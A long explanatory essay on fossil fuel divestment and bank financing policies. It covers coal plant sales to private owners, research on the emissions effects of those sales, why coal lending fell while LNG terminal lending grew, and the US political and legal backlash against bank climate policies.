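The utility and the bank can each report a 25% cut, although the plant burns as much coal as before. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used accounting standard, the utility should also remove the plant from its baseline, the past year against which it measures progress. If the utility emitted 20 million tonnes in that year, the baseline falls to 15 million and the sale does not count towards its target, though it can still publicise the fall in its total emissions.

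An exclusion policy can also reward the sale. If the sale cut coal from 24% to 18% of the utility's revenue, a bank that excludes companies above 20% could lend to it again.

The sale adds emissions only if the new owner runs the plant for longer or at higher output than the old one would have. If the utility would have closed it in 2030 and the fund keeps it open until 2040, the sale adds 50 million tonnes. If the utility would also have run it until 2040, the sale only moves the emissions from the utility's accounts to the fund's.

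### Three exits, and a company that kept its coal

Anglo American, a London-listed mining group, left South African thermal coal in June 2021 by moving the mines into a new company, Thungela, and giving its own shareholders one Thungela share for every ten Anglo American shares they held (Anglo American, 2021). Thungela is a listed company, so it still publishes accounts and holds annual meetings. Its shares fell 16% on their first day in London (Shares Magazine, *Anglo American spin-off Thungela tumbles 16% in first day of trading*) and closed at 21.90 rand in Johannesburg.

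Thungela produced 16.5 million tonnes of thermal coal a year when it listed (JSE, 2021). In 2025 its South African mines produced 13.9 million tonnes for export, according to Thungela's *Annual Financial Statements 2025* (2026). If the two figures count the same coal, output fell by about 16%. Poor service on the state railway may explain some of the fall, since Miningmx's *Thungela slides into full year loss after R8.8bn asset impairment* attributed the rise in output in 2025 largely to better rail service. But Thungela's Ensham mine in Australia produced 4.0 million tonnes, so the company mined more coal in total than it did at listing.

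Thungela's dividends for 2024 and 2025 came to 17 rand a share, more than three-quarters of the closing price on its first day of trading. Investors who sold at the start because they did not want to own coal passed that income to investors who were willing to own it.

Vattenfall, a utility owned by the Swedish state, had to pay to get rid of its German business in lignite, a soft brown coal with high emissions. In 2016 it handed its mines and power stations in eastern Germany to EPH, a privately owned Czech energy group, and a financial partner. Vattenfall included about €1.7 billion in cash because the buyers also took on the cost of restoring the mined land. The business, now called LEAG, still mines and burns lignite and has until 2038 to stop under German law.

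In January 2021 Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold the Umuechem oil field in Nigeria to Trans-Niger Oil & Gas, a private equity-backed company. Shell's Nigerian subsidiary received $533 million for its 30% stake in the wider licence area. *Transferred Emissions*, a study by Malek, Baxter and colleagues for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, used satellite images to track flaring, the burning of unwanted gas at the well. It found almost no routine flaring from 2013 until the sale, and about 4.1 million cubic feet a week afterwards. The new owner also said it wanted to triple oil production in the licence area.

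Glencore, the mining and trading group, considered splitting off its coal business, as Anglo American had, but dropped the plan in August 2024 after consulting shareholders. More than 95% of those who expressed a preference wanted to keep the business, mainly for the cash it earns. Some climate-minded investors also prefer this outcome, because they can still question a listed company about when it will close its mines.

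### Whether pressure causes the sales

The best evidence that pressure leads companies to sell comes from sales of factories. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied 888 sales of polluting American industrial plants between 2000 and 2020. After a publicly reported environmental incident, such as a fine or criticism over emissions, a company was 1.3 percentage points more likely to sell a polluting plant, almost doubling the usual rate. Such incidents had no effect on sales of plants that released no toxic chemicals, so the companies were probably responding to environmental criticism rather than just raising cash.

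Large emitters around the world seem to have done the same after the Paris Agreement. Berg, Ma and Streitz (2023), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, found that these companies cut their emissions by 11% to 15% compared with listed companies that attract less attention. Most of the cut came from selling polluting assets. The companies did not close more of these assets, and the paper found no sign that they tried harder to reduce emissions in other ways. Another version of the paper estimated that sales had moved 369 million tonnes of emissions to new owners, mainly from Europe to the rest of the world.

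Andonov and Rauh (2024), in *The Shifting Finance of Electricity Generation*, followed more than 11,000 American power plants from 2005 to 2020. The share of electricity from plants owned by listed American utilities fell from 70% to 54%, while the share from plants owned by private equity, institutional investors and foreign companies rose from 7% to 24%. Andonov and Rauh found no support for the idea that environmental ratings or shareholder activism drove the change. Local market rules mattered much more. Utilities were about three times as likely to sell a plant in states where independent producers could compete to supply power.

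Much of the shift came from new plants. Private equity funds were more likely than utilities to build wind, solar and gas plants, and most of the existing plants they bought were fairly new gas plants. The three groups of new owners together produced only 10% of the country's coal power in 2020. That small share is the main reason Green and Vallee considered such sales a limited threat to their finding that bank policies closed coal plants.

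### Whether new owners run plants longer or dirtier

Duchin and colleagues compared sold plants with similar unsold plants, using data on the toxic releases that factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Pollution did not fall after a sale, either in total or relative to production. The sellers' and buyers' other plants did not become cleaner either. Sold plants stayed open about as long as unsold ones.

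The sellers' environmental ratings nevertheless improved, and they were less likely to face enforcement action from the agency. The buyers were more often private and less often covered by environmental ratings. Many were already suppliers, customers or partners of the seller, so a company could sell a plant and keep using what it made. These results concern toxic chemicals, so they are only indirect evidence about carbon dioxide.

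Fossil fuel power plants that utilities sold became cleaner in one respect, needing less fuel for each unit of electricity within two years of the sale. The new owners' plants as a group used about 5% less fuel than the utilities' plants, and the new owners did not run them harder. Most of these sales involved gas plants, so the result is weak evidence about old coal plants.

Andonov and Rauh also found that listed utilities were more likely to retire their coal plants than to sell them. After allowing for a plant's age, size, fuel and state, private equity funds closed plants about as often as utilities did, but foreign companies closed them only about half as often. If foreign companies had matched the utilities' closure rate, 23 more fossil fuel plants would have shut over the 16 years, or about 1.4 a year.

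Private equity funds appeared to retire coal and oil plants more slowly than utilities, but they owned so few that the difference could be due to chance. The data also end in 2020, before electricity demand from AI made old plants more valuable. In 2025 the fund manager Energy Capital Partners paid $2.3 billion for a group of gas and coal plants, according to Energy Connects' *Private Equity Wins Big by Flipping Gas Plants to Producers* (2026). About five months later it agreed to sell three of the gas plants to Talen, a power producer. A fund that can resell a plant so quickly has a good reason to keep it running.

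The evidence on oil and gas is more worrying but weaker. Malek and colleagues counted 2,995 sales of oil and gas fields and similar assets from 2017 to 2021. In 886, a listed company sold to a private one, and in 541, a private company sold to a listed one. In 155, a company with a net-zero target sold to one without, more than twice as many as went the other way. These counts track who owns the assets but not how the buyers ran them. Malek and colleagues also used the targets companies had in early 2022, so a company that sold assets in 2017 and adopted a target in 2021 counts as a net-zero seller.

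To see what happened on the ground, they examined three sales, including the Nigerian one. The others were in Texas:

- Apache sold about 2,100 wells to Slant Operating in July 2021, of which 859 were inactive and could leak methane until someone plugged them. Apache had been plugging 169 wells a year in the region. At Slant's past rate, it would need more than 120 years to plug the inactive wells it bought.
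- Oasis Petroleum sold more than 100 wells to Percussion Petroleum II in March 2021. They flared 11.7% of their gas in the six months before the sale, compared with 1.5% for the surrounding basin, and the rate hardly changed afterwards.

The study's own figures show that the listed company was already flaring heavily before the Oasis sale, which the study presents as a case of higher flaring. The new owner did not improve, while others in the basin did. Malek and colleagues chose all three cases from sales they had already classed as risky, partly because good data existed, and they say the cases do not represent oil and gas sales in general.

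Private owners may do worse over time, partly because they have no share price to protect. *Carbon Firm Devaluation and Green Actions* (Choi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that listed companies with high emissions reduced their emissions when investors marked down their shares relative to those of cleaner companies. Private companies with high emissions showed no similar trend. If this pattern holds, a sale can remove pressure that might later have made the plant cleaner, even when the new owner changes nothing at first.

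### Who finances the buyers

Some of the private owners' money comes from the pension funds that campaigners ask to sell their coal and oil shares. A pension fund can commit money to a private equity fund or buy a plant alongside one. In 2018, for example, the Canada Pension Plan's investment board joined Energy Capital Partners in buying Calpine, a large American power producer. Pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds that owned American power plants directly shared ownership with another kind of investor in 87% of cases. A pension fund could therefore sell its shares in a listed utility and still own part of a gas plant that the utility used to run.

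Private credit funds can lend to the buyers, and KKR was among the lenders for Peabody's planned purchase of five mines. Green and Vallee's check for hidden loans covered only listed companies, which must publish their debt agreements. Private buyers usually do not have to, so the check cannot rule out private credit in sales to them.

Commodity traders can also finance a mine by paying for its coal in advance. A trader might pay $100 million today for coal that the mine will deliver over the next three years, at a discount that serves as interest. The trader often borrows from banks through a general credit line, so a bank that refuses to lend to the mine may still help fund it. *Banking on Climate Chaos* would record that bank's loan as financing for the trader, without linking it to the mine.

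Outsiders can track a plant's operations more easily than its financing. The US government publishes each power plant's monthly output, and satellites can detect flaring in countries where companies report little. But the government's records do not give each owner's share of a jointly owned plant, and Andonov and Rauh had to collect ownership data by hand from regulators' announcements, commercial databases and news reports. Malek and colleagues found that many oil and gas sales had no published price or financial adviser, especially in emerging markets, and campaigners cannot rank lenders on loans that are not disclosed.

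### Lower prices and closure clauses

Defenders of divestment reply that a sale still hurts the owner if few buyers are left, because the price falls. Duchin and colleagues found evidence of such a discount, estimating that in sales of the dirtiest quarter of plants, buyers gained about $400 million more in value than sellers did.

A discount could also discourage new plants. Suppose a developer plans to build a $2 billion plant and sell it after ten years for $1 billion. If it now expects only $600 million, the $400 million loss is worth about $154 million today at a 10% discount rate. That is nearly 8% of the cost of the plant, enough to stop a project with thin profits.

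The discount does much less to close existing plants. The new owner will run a plant as long as the electricity brings in more than the fuel, repairs and wages cost, whatever it paid for the plant. A low price may even help the plant survive, since the buyer has less debt to repay when power prices fall. The discount doesn't seem to deter sellers either. In Duchin and colleagues' data, investors reacted better to sales of dirtier plants, with returns 3 to 4 percentage points higher for plants in the top quarter for pollution than for those in the bottom quarter.

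A seller can also write a closing date into the contract. Suppose the utility's coal plant earns $60 million a year and could run for another 15 years. At a 10% discount rate, a buyer would pay up to about $456 million for it. If the contract requires the plant to close after five years, the buyer would pay up to about $227 million. Provided that no other coal plant makes up the lost electricity, the seller prevents 50 million tonnes of emissions by giving up $229 million, or about $4.60 a tonne. That is very cheap for a climate measure, but the seller's shareholders would have to accept about half the price.

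The seller would also have to enforce the clause, and it has little reason to sue over a plant it no longer owns. The clause would need to bind later buyers as well, since a fund may sell within months. Proposals so far have been weaker. In guidance published in January 2023, the Environmental Defense Fund and the investor group Ceres asked sellers to make buyers continue their plans for cutting emissions (Holland, 2023), but did not ask for a closing date.

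Banks that advise on these sales could require such terms. Five of the six largest American banks advised on billions of dollars of oil and gas sales between 2017 and 2021, according to Malek and colleagues, and all five then belonged to the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Campaigners can name these banks and press them in public, which they can rarely do with a private fund that lends to the buyer.

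## Why coal was easier to cut off than oil and gas

Of the world's 65 largest banks, 44 had a coal policy in 2025 and 34 had an oil and gas policy in May 2026, according to ESG Dive. The oil and gas policies restrict much less than the coal policies. Only five of the banks refuse to finance new terminals for exporting liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it.

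Vallee (2024), in slides about his study with Green, suggested that coal policies could be a blueprint for oil and gas. Banks have not followed it so far, probably because banks in Europe and North America had little to lose by dropping coal companies but a lot to lose by dropping gas companies. Oil and gas also differ from coal in who needs to borrow, what customers can use instead and how governments treat the industry.

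### What the business was worth to banks

The table compares coal with all fossil fuel financing. The coal figures come from Stand.earth's *Three Years After Glasgow*, which presents Urgewald's research on 650 banks. The totals are calculated from Banking on Climate Chaos, which covers about 2,000 banks.

| Home country of the banks | Coal, average per year, 2022–2024 | All fossil fuels, 2024 | Coal's share |
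|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $17 billion | $361 billion | about 5% |
| Japan | $7 billion | about $115 billion | about 6% |
| China | $83 billion | about $164 billion | about 50% |
| All countries | $128 billion | about $1,130 billion | about 11% |

An American bank that gave up coal gave up about a twentieth of its fossil fuel business, while a typical Chinese bank doing the same would give up half. The fees were small too. Bloomberg's *Banks Notch Higher Fees From Green Bonds Than Fossil Fuel Debt* (2026) reports that the biggest Wall Street banks earned about $2.9 billion from oil, gas and coal companies in 2025, compared with $3.7 billion from climate-related loans and bonds. If coal companies paid fees in proportion to their share of the financing, they paid between $150 million and $320 million.

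Green and Vallee found the same pattern in lending. Coal companies received 8% of lending at the average bank with a coal policy, and 17% at the average bank with substantial coal business. These shares include loans to utilities that also own gas plants and wind farms. Coal's share of lending helps explain why banks gave up coal before oil, but it did not predict how strict a bank's coal policy was.

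### Who needs to borrow

Green and Vallee cite a figure of 81% for capital's share of the value added in "petroleum and coal products" to show how much the coal industry depends on capital. But that category consists mostly of oil refineries, so the figure fits oil at least as well as coal. The two industries differ more in who provides their capital than in how much they need.

Oil and gas companies get their money in several ways:

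- Large listed companies pay for most new wells from the sale of oil and gas. Of the six biggest Western ones (ExxonMobil, Shell, BP, Chevron, TotalEnergies and Eni), none was among the ten companies that received the most bank financing from 2021 to 2025.
- State-owned companies can use their own income and their governments' money. Saudi Aramco received $16.9 billion from banks in 2024 but only $545 million in 2023. National oil companies have accounted for a growing share of spending on oil and gas production, according to S&P Global.
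- Smaller producers, including many that drill in American shale, depend more on credit lines and bonds. When oil is expensive, they can also pay for more of their drilling from sales.
- Pipeline and terminal companies borrow heavily because they must build for years before they earn anything. The pipeline company Enbridge received $122.7 billion from 2021 to 2025, more than any other fossil fuel company.
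- Commodity traders borrow to buy cargoes. Vitol received $91.0 billion over the same five years.

Suppose an oil company has $40 billion a year left after running costs and taxes, and spends half on new wells and pays half to its shareholders. If every bank refuses to serve it and $5 billion of its debt falls due, it can repay the debt by cutting the payments to shareholders to $15 billion, and still drill as many wells as before. A terminal developer with an income of $2 billion can't fund a $10 billion terminal by cutting payments to its shareholders.

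Large oil companies still use banks when borrowing is convenient. TotalEnergies received $16.9 billion in 2025, up from about $9 billion the year before. Banking on Climate Chaos links the increase partly to the East African Crude Oil Pipeline. A bank's refusal may raise such a company's costs a little but is unlikely to stop its projects.

### The number of lenders

Green and Vallee counted 1,058 banks that had financed the coal industry, so coal companies do not have unusually few lenders. But the 74 banks that had adopted a coal policy, 7% of the total, had supplied about 60% of the industry's debt.

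Bank financing for fossil fuels as a whole is also concentrated. The 65 largest banks supplied about 74% of it in 2025, and twelve of them supplied 38.5%. If those 65 banks adopted strict oil and gas policies, they would withdraw a larger share of the industry's bank financing than the coal policies withdrew from coal. So the number of lenders doesn't explain why coal was easier to cut off.

### The price of the alternatives

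A power company can replace coal with gas, wind or solar, and a bank that refuses to finance the coal plant will usually finance the replacement. In the January 2024 version of Green and Vallee, one standard deviation more exposure to strict bank policies cut borrowing by about 27% for mining companies and about 7% for power companies, though the 7% fall could be due to chance. The difference fits the idea that power companies could still borrow for something other than coal.

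Drivers, airlines and chemical plants cannot replace oil as easily as power companies can replace coal. *Banks are financing the fossil fuel industry's next growth strategy* (Winters, 2026) reports that major lenders are financing the industry's turn towards plastics, pesticides and other petrochemicals, which would still have buyers if drivers switched to electric cars.

Coal's decline depends on cheap alternatives. When the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, wholesale gas prices roughly doubled in the European Union and rose sharply across Asia. Some Asian countries may now keep coal plants running longer, according to the International Energy Agency's annual investment report, as described in Mining Day's *Fossil fuel spending to hit decade high as renewables growth falls*. International Finance reported that the agency also expects coal investment to reach $180 billion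 in 2026, the highest in 14 years. China and India account for most of the growth, and much of it would have happened without the war.

### Governments, companies and workers

Governments turned against coal much earlier than against oil and gas. They began to restrict public finance for coal plants in 2013, but the first high-level international talks on phasing out all fossil fuels took place only in April 2026, when 57 countries met in Colombia, according to Banking on Climate Chaos. The International Energy Agency's net-zero roadmap also set dates for ending coal use, by 2030 in rich countries and by 2040 worldwide, so a bank that adopted them could say it was following official advice.

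Coal companies also have less political influence than oil and gas companies, at least in the West. The median company in Green and Vallee's sample had assets of $5.8 billion, while Enbridge received $24.0 billion from banks in 2025 alone. The influence of workers is harder to compare, because coal regions can have political power even when few people still work in the mines, as Germany's 2038 deadline for lignite suggests. Coal's weaker political position probably made bank policies easier to adopt, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the industry's falling profits, which also reduced coal's workforce and influence.

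### The gas terminals of 2025

LNG developers depend heavily on debt, but banks still finance them, so dependence on debt alone does not make a company vulnerable. Venture Global received $32.9 billion from banks in 2025, more than 14 times its profit of $2.26 billion, although part of such financing replaces old debt. NextDecade, which is building the Rio Grande terminal that Chubb stopped insuring, received $13.7 billion, up from about $1.5 billion in 2024.

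If most banks had refused, these companies could hardly have built their terminals. Instead, the 65 banks provided 84% more financing to companies expanding pipelines, terminals and storage. More than half of the Japanese banks' fossil fuel financing went to companies based in the United States. Chinese banks, over which campaigners in London or New York have little influence, helped finance Venture Global, NextDecade and two other American developers.

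Long sales contracts make these loans attractive. Suppose a developer borrows $7 billion for a $10 billion terminal, at 6% interest over 15 years. It owes the banks about $720 million a year. If its sales contracts leave it $1.2 billion a year after running costs, it can pay the banks comfortably as long as the buyers pay. Owners of old coal plants in the United States could rarely offer lenders that much security while cheap gas was taking their customers.

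Banks can also defend gas on climate grounds, because new gas supply often reduces the use of dirtier coal, as Semafor's *Wall Street still loves fossil fuels* notes. But Rainforest Action Network's research director, Niko Lusiani, points out in Truthdig's *Fossil Fuel Financing Surges as Big Banks Retreat From Climate Pledges* (2026) that importing countries are quickly adding solar power and batteries, and that new terminals commit the world to at least two more decades of emissions. Both arguments can be right, because gas may replace coal in one country and delay solar power in another.

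The Iran war began in February 2026, so it cannot explain the boom of 2025. But it has made the terminals look like a better investment by cutting off about a fifth of the world's LNG supply. The IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* puts gas investment in 2026 at $330 billion, the highest in a decade.

The boom suggests that the share of lenders willing to refuse matters more than how much a company needs to borrow. Terminal developers may need banks even more than coal companies do, but banks had strong reasons to serve them. The attempt to stop the terminals failed because pressure did not change most banks' policies. A campaign against a large oil company could change banks' policies and still fail, because the company can pay for its own wells.

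Banks may still stop financing liquefied natural gas (LNG) terminals. Richard Brooks of the campaign group Stand.earth told Truthdig that analysts had been predicting a glut of LNG, and that demand was falling permanently in important European and Asian markets. The LNG exporter Venture Global sells about 30% of its 2026 cargoes at current market prices, so a glut would quickly cut its income. If banks then started refusing to finance terminals, that would suggest they respond to campaigners mainly when a business is already in trouble.

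### Whether coal was already a bad business

Sceptics can argue that banks in Europe and North America dropped coal because it was no longer profitable, and would have done so without any campaign. Much of the evidence fits this view. American banks restricted loans to coal miners while the industry was collapsing, and they kept financing oil and gas. Chinese banks, whose coal clients were growing, mostly adopted no coal policy.

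But this reading also implies that companies with equally poor prospects should lose their loans at about the same rate, whichever banks they use. Green and Vallee found they did not. In the January 2024 version of their paper, one standard deviation more exposure to strict bank policies went with about 15% less borrowing among coal companies worldwide, and about 20% less among companies of similar size in the same country. If coal's decline in Europe and North America had produced the result, the effect should have been smaller in the second comparison. It was not, though the difference between the two estimates is well within the margin of error.

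They also allowed for how fast each company's borrowing had grown before banks adopted the policies. Past growth strongly predicted later borrowing, but including it hardly changed the estimated effect of the policies, so a decline already under way is unlikely to explain the result.

The miners' record profits in 2021 and 2022 did not bring the banks back either, although a bank that cared only about short-term profits would have had good reason to return.

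The sceptics are therefore probably right that so many banks were willing to adopt coal policies because leaving a declining industry cost them little, but wrong that the policies made no difference. The banks' leaving sped up the decline, at least for companies that relied on the strictest banks.

### Metallurgical coal and coal in Asia

Most coal policies exempt metallurgical coal, even though it can be a tiny part of a bank's business. Between 2022 and 2024, companies expanding metallurgical coal mines received only about 0.4% of the fossil fuel financing from each of BNP Paribas and Crédit Agricole. The two banks could have dropped these companies at little cost, but they ruled out financing only for the new mines.

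Companies that mine metallurgical coal often mine thermal coal too, and they borrow from the same banks. But metallurgical coal is sold to steelmakers, who have fewer affordable alternatives than power companies. Habit may also matter, because campaigners spent years on thermal coal before turning to metallurgical coal.

Different lenders finance coal in Asia. Commercial banks provided $385 billion to coal companies between 2022 and 2024, and Chinese banks accounted for $248 billion of it. The annual total hardly changed, going from $132 billion in 2022 to $123 billion in 2023 and $130 billion in 2024, according to BankTrack.

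Financing for expansion then rose in 2025, when the 65 largest banks provided about $84 billion to companies expanding coal mines, up 77%, and $81 billion to companies expanding coal power, up 40%. Chinese companies received about 83% of the mining money and 87% of the power money. Companies in the rest of the world received roughly $14 billion for mining and $11 billion for power, compared with $481 billion for companies expanding oil and gas.

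Coal was therefore cut off only in part of the world. Chinese coal companies also need a great deal of capital, but their government wants them to have it, and they can borrow it from Chinese banks. More than 86% of Chinese banks' fossil fuel financing in 2025 went to Chinese companies, so those companies lose little when a Western bank withdraws from China.

### When refusing finance or insurance works

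A refusal is most likely to change what a company does when:

- Most of the lenders or insurers that could serve the company refuse it. Banks with coal policies had supplied about 60% of the industry's debt, whereas Operation Choke Point pressed too few banks to cut off payday lenders.
- The company cannot operate or build without the service. Coal miners and terminal developers need outside money, while Saudi Aramco managed with almost none from banks in 2023. Even a profitable American mine can close for lack of insurance cover.
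- The refusal covers the whole company. Policies against mountaintop removal did not reduce lending to the companies that used it, and a ban on project loans misses nearly all fossil fuel deals.
- The company is small and has no other business. One standard deviation more exposure cut borrowing by about 36% at small coal companies and 14% at large ones. It cut borrowing by 34% at companies that depended heavily on coal and 11% at the others. The estimates for large and less dependent companies could be due to chance.
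- No owner with other sources of money can take over the asset. Foreign owners closed American power plants about half as often as utilities did. The evidence that pressure on banks causes such sales is weak.

Enough lenders or insurers are likely to refuse only under some further conditions, for which the evidence comes mostly from comparing industries and is less certain:

- They give up little by refusing. Coal was about 5% of American banks' fossil fuel financing and about half of Chinese banks'. Insurers that earned more of their premiums from fossil fuels were also less likely to adopt a coal policy.
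- The company's customers have an affordable alternative. Banks restricted thermal coal much more often than metallurgical coal, even when the same companies mined both.
- The government accepts that the industry will shrink. Western governments restricted public money for coal abroad before most banks adopted policies, while China's state-owned banks kept lending to coal companies at home. A government can also replace the missing service itself, as North Dakota considered doing with insurance for its coal companies.

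## The political backlash in the United States and the retreat of the banks

In 2021 Texas barred its public bodies from doing business with financial firms that "boycott" energy companies. Republican officials in other states copied the law, sued asset managers and investigated climate alliances. From 2025 federal regulators also treated exclusion policies as debanking, the refusal of banking services to a lawful customer. That October the Net-Zero Banking Alliance closed, and JPMorgan Chase dropped its bans on financing coal and Arctic oil projects. The timing suggests that politics drove the banks' retreat more than energy prices did. But many of the abandoned commitments had restricted little lending, so ending them probably freed little money for coal.

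### State laws against boycotts of energy companies

Jones Day's *Federal Court Finds Texas Energy Anti-Boycott Statute Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that under Texas Senate Bill 13, the state comptroller, who manages the state's finances, lists financial companies that boycott the energy industry, and state investment funds may not invest in them. A company that wants a contract with a public body must also certify that it does not boycott energy companies.

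The law defines a boycott as "taking any action" intended to penalise or harm an energy company, or to limit commercial relations with it, without an "ordinary business purpose". A bank clearly has such a purpose if it turns down a coal mine because it expects the mine to lose money. If it turns down every new coal mine under a published policy, it can argue that the policy is also a judgement about risk, but the comptroller may disagree and list the bank.

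Texas's first list, in 2022, named BlackRock and nine European companies, including BNP Paribas and UBS. By early 2026 the list had grown to more than a dozen companies and about 332 investment funds (Wilson 2026, *Texas Climate Investing Blacklist Stays on Ice*). Texas removed BlackRock in June 2025, after the firm left two climate initiatives. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd 2026) describes how the firm has since won back the state's Republican leaders while investing in data centres and the gas plants that power them.

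Supporters of these laws appeal to fiduciary duty, the obligation to manage other people's money in the owners' interest. They argue that a pension fund should not give up returns to cut emissions. But a blacklist also makes pension funds choose investments for a political reason. Texas funds sold billions of dollars of holdings to comply, whether or not the sales were good for pensioners.

The American Sustainable Business Council, a trade group, challenged the law in court in 2024. In February 2026 Alan Albright, a federal judge appointed by President Trump, struck it down. He found that it let Texas punish companies for protected speech, such as arguing against reliance on fossil fuels, and that its definition of a boycott was unconstitutionally vague. Texas answered that it was only choosing where to put public money. The law firm Jones Day thought an appeals court might find the ruling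 too broad, because a decision to limit business with a company is not necessarily speech.

In April Albright refused to let Texas enforce the law during its appeal. An appeals court panel overrode him, and by June 4 the state was enforcing it again (Pierog 2026, *Texas resumes enforcing fossil fuel 'boycotter' law after appeals court action*). At the hearing on November 5, the appeals judges said there "seems to be an arbitrariness" in the law (Brewer 2026, *5th Circ. Pushes Texas To Explain ESG Energy Boycott Law*). The law was in force in late 2026, but the court had not yet decided whether it was constitutional. Wilson expected a ruling in the first half of 2027.

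By early 2023, sixteen other states had passed or proposed similar laws, and the results have been mixed. A federal court blocked Missouri's disclosure rules for brokers in 2024. In April 2026, Oklahoma's supreme court struck down that state's law as it applied to the public employees' pension fund.

### What the Texas laws cost cities and schools

*Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2023) studies what happened to Texas cities and school districts when several large banks left the state's municipal bond market at once. Senate Bill 13 took effect on September 1, 2021, together with Senate Bill 19, which bars contracts with banks that restrict business with the firearms industry. Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Fidelity Capital Markets then stopped bidding for new Texas municipal bonds. They had handled about 35% of the market, according to the Wharton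 School's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton.

Interest rates rose everywhere in 2022, so higher borrowing costs in Texas would be weak evidence that the laws had raised them. Because cities tend to return to the same bank, Garrett and Ivanov compared cities that had relied heavily on the five firms with cities that had not, before and after the laws. They made the same comparison in other states, where the firms had stayed. The two groups' borrowing costs had moved together for the five years before the laws. When Garrett and Ivanov repeated the test as if the laws had taken effect in September 2019, they found no such effect on bond auctions.

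A city whose reliance on the five firms was one standard deviation higher paid about 0.10 percentage points more interest. Cities that had raised most of their money through the five paid up to 0.41 points more. On a $50 million loan repaid in full after 20 years, an extra 0.41 points would cost a school district $205,000 a year, or $4.1 million in total. Garrett and Ivanov estimate that Texas issuers incurred $300 million to $500 million in extra interest on the $31.8 billion they borrowed in the first eight months, or about 1% to 1.6% of the amount borrowed.

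The most likely reason is weaker competition among banks. In auctions, where the bank that accepts the lowest interest rate wins, fewer banks bid, their bids varied more and the winning rate was higher. Many issuers switched to negotiating with a single bank, which reduced the swings in price but did not remove the extra cost.

The estimate covers both laws, and the firearms law may account for much of it. Four of the five firms had adopted gun policies, and Garrett and Ivanov think that law targeted them in particular. The study also ends after eight months, so it cannot show whether other banks later moved in and brought prices down.

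The result supports the campaigners' case more than the legislators'. It shows that even in a large, competitive market, borrowers pay more when lenders with about a third of the business leave together. Texas cities still raised their $31.8 billion, but a coal mining company cannot levy taxes to repay its debts and has fewer willing lenders, so a similar withdrawal should hurt it more.

### The coal antitrust suit and the investigations of climate alliances

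In 2024 Texas and other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, the three largest index fund managers, which owned large stakes in competing American coal companies. Antitrust law forbids rival companies to agree to produce less, because customers then pay more. The states claim that the managers achieved the same result by using their position as shareholders to press the coal companies to cut output in the name of climate policy, which raised the price of coal and electricity. A fund with shares in only one miner would lose if that miner alone cut output, but a fund with shares in all of them could gain from the higher price.

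The federal Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission filed a statement supporting the suit. The managers say there is no evidence that they tried to limit coal output or worked together to cut emissions. They also argue that the chain from their investments to household electricity bills "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties" (Perera 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*).

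Vanguard settled on February 26, 2026, for $29.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing. It promised not to direct companies' strategies, threaten to sell their shares, nominate directors or file shareholder proposals, according to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026). Vanguard said these restrictions matched its long-standing practices, so the settlement may change little about its behavior, but it rules out the tactics that climate groups want large investors to use. In November the judge dismissed part of the case against BlackRock and State Street but let stand the claims that Iowa and Nebraska brought for their electricity consumers, according to Jarvis (2026), in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*.

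The accusation of collusion fits badly with the one about fiduciary duty. *Attorney General Paxton Secures Historic, Industry-Changing Agreement with Vanguard*, from the Texas Attorney General's Office, claims that BlackRock's efforts "produced massive profits for itself and its co-conspirators". If coal companies did earn more, the savers who owned shares in them through BlackRock's funds earned more too. The states could still be right that electricity customers paid for those profits.

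States also opened investigations into the joint climate commitments of banks and insurers, and Republicans in Congress accused the participants of breaking antitrust law. The House Judiciary Committee demanded documents from investor groups and asset managers, and its staff published a report in June 2024 that called them a "climate cartel". A congressional committee can make a bank hand over internal emails and question its executives in public, though it cannot fine the bank or decide whether it broke the law. The insurers' and banks' net-zero alliances both closed before any court had ruled on whether they were legal.

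Antitrust law is a particular problem for climate campaigns because a refusal to lend works best when most lenders join it. A bank that stops financing coal on its own is in little legal danger, but banks that agree to stop together may be accused of a group boycott. Campaigners can reduce the risk by pressing each bank separately, but then the banks lose the assurance an alliance would give them that their rivals will not take the business.

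### Federal debanking measures

On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking". According to The Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank "Debanking Activities"* (2026), the term covers restricting a customer's services because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of a lawful business that the bank "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons". A bank may therefore be accused of debanking if it turns down a financially sound coal mine to avoid protests, though it may still turn down one that looks unlikely to repay.

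The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is mainly responsible for carrying out the order. Since September 2025 it has been able to consider a bank's debanking record when it judges licensing applications and rates the bank's service to poorer neighbourhoods. In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another regulator, banned their examiners from criticising a bank over reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity about a client will harm the bank. OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) summarises the rule, which binds the regulators and does not oblige a bank to lend to anyone.

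The OCC also investigated the nine largest national banks: JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citibank, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank, Capital One, PNC, TD and BMO. In its preliminary findings, OCC (2025) reported that most of them had restricted finance for Arctic oil and for new or expanded coal mines and plants. The final report of October 14, 2026, drew on nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. In it, the OCC faulted the banks for vague reputation policies without measurable standards but cited no violation of law, according to The National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices*. The OCC admitted it could not quantify how much debanking had occurred. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced an investigation of the banks the same day, and the OCC is considering further rules.

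The review also produced evidence that campaigns had worked. One bank's staff had justified its coal restrictions by a "high level of protest, headline and mission-related reputation risk". The OCC concluded that activist campaigns, shareholder resolutions and pressure from politicians had contributed to such policies, and that banks copied one another to avoid standing out. The agency wants to show that the policies were political, so it may have chosen examples that support that view. Still, a bank's internal explanation is more direct evidence of its motives than the tendency of large banks to adopt stricter policies.

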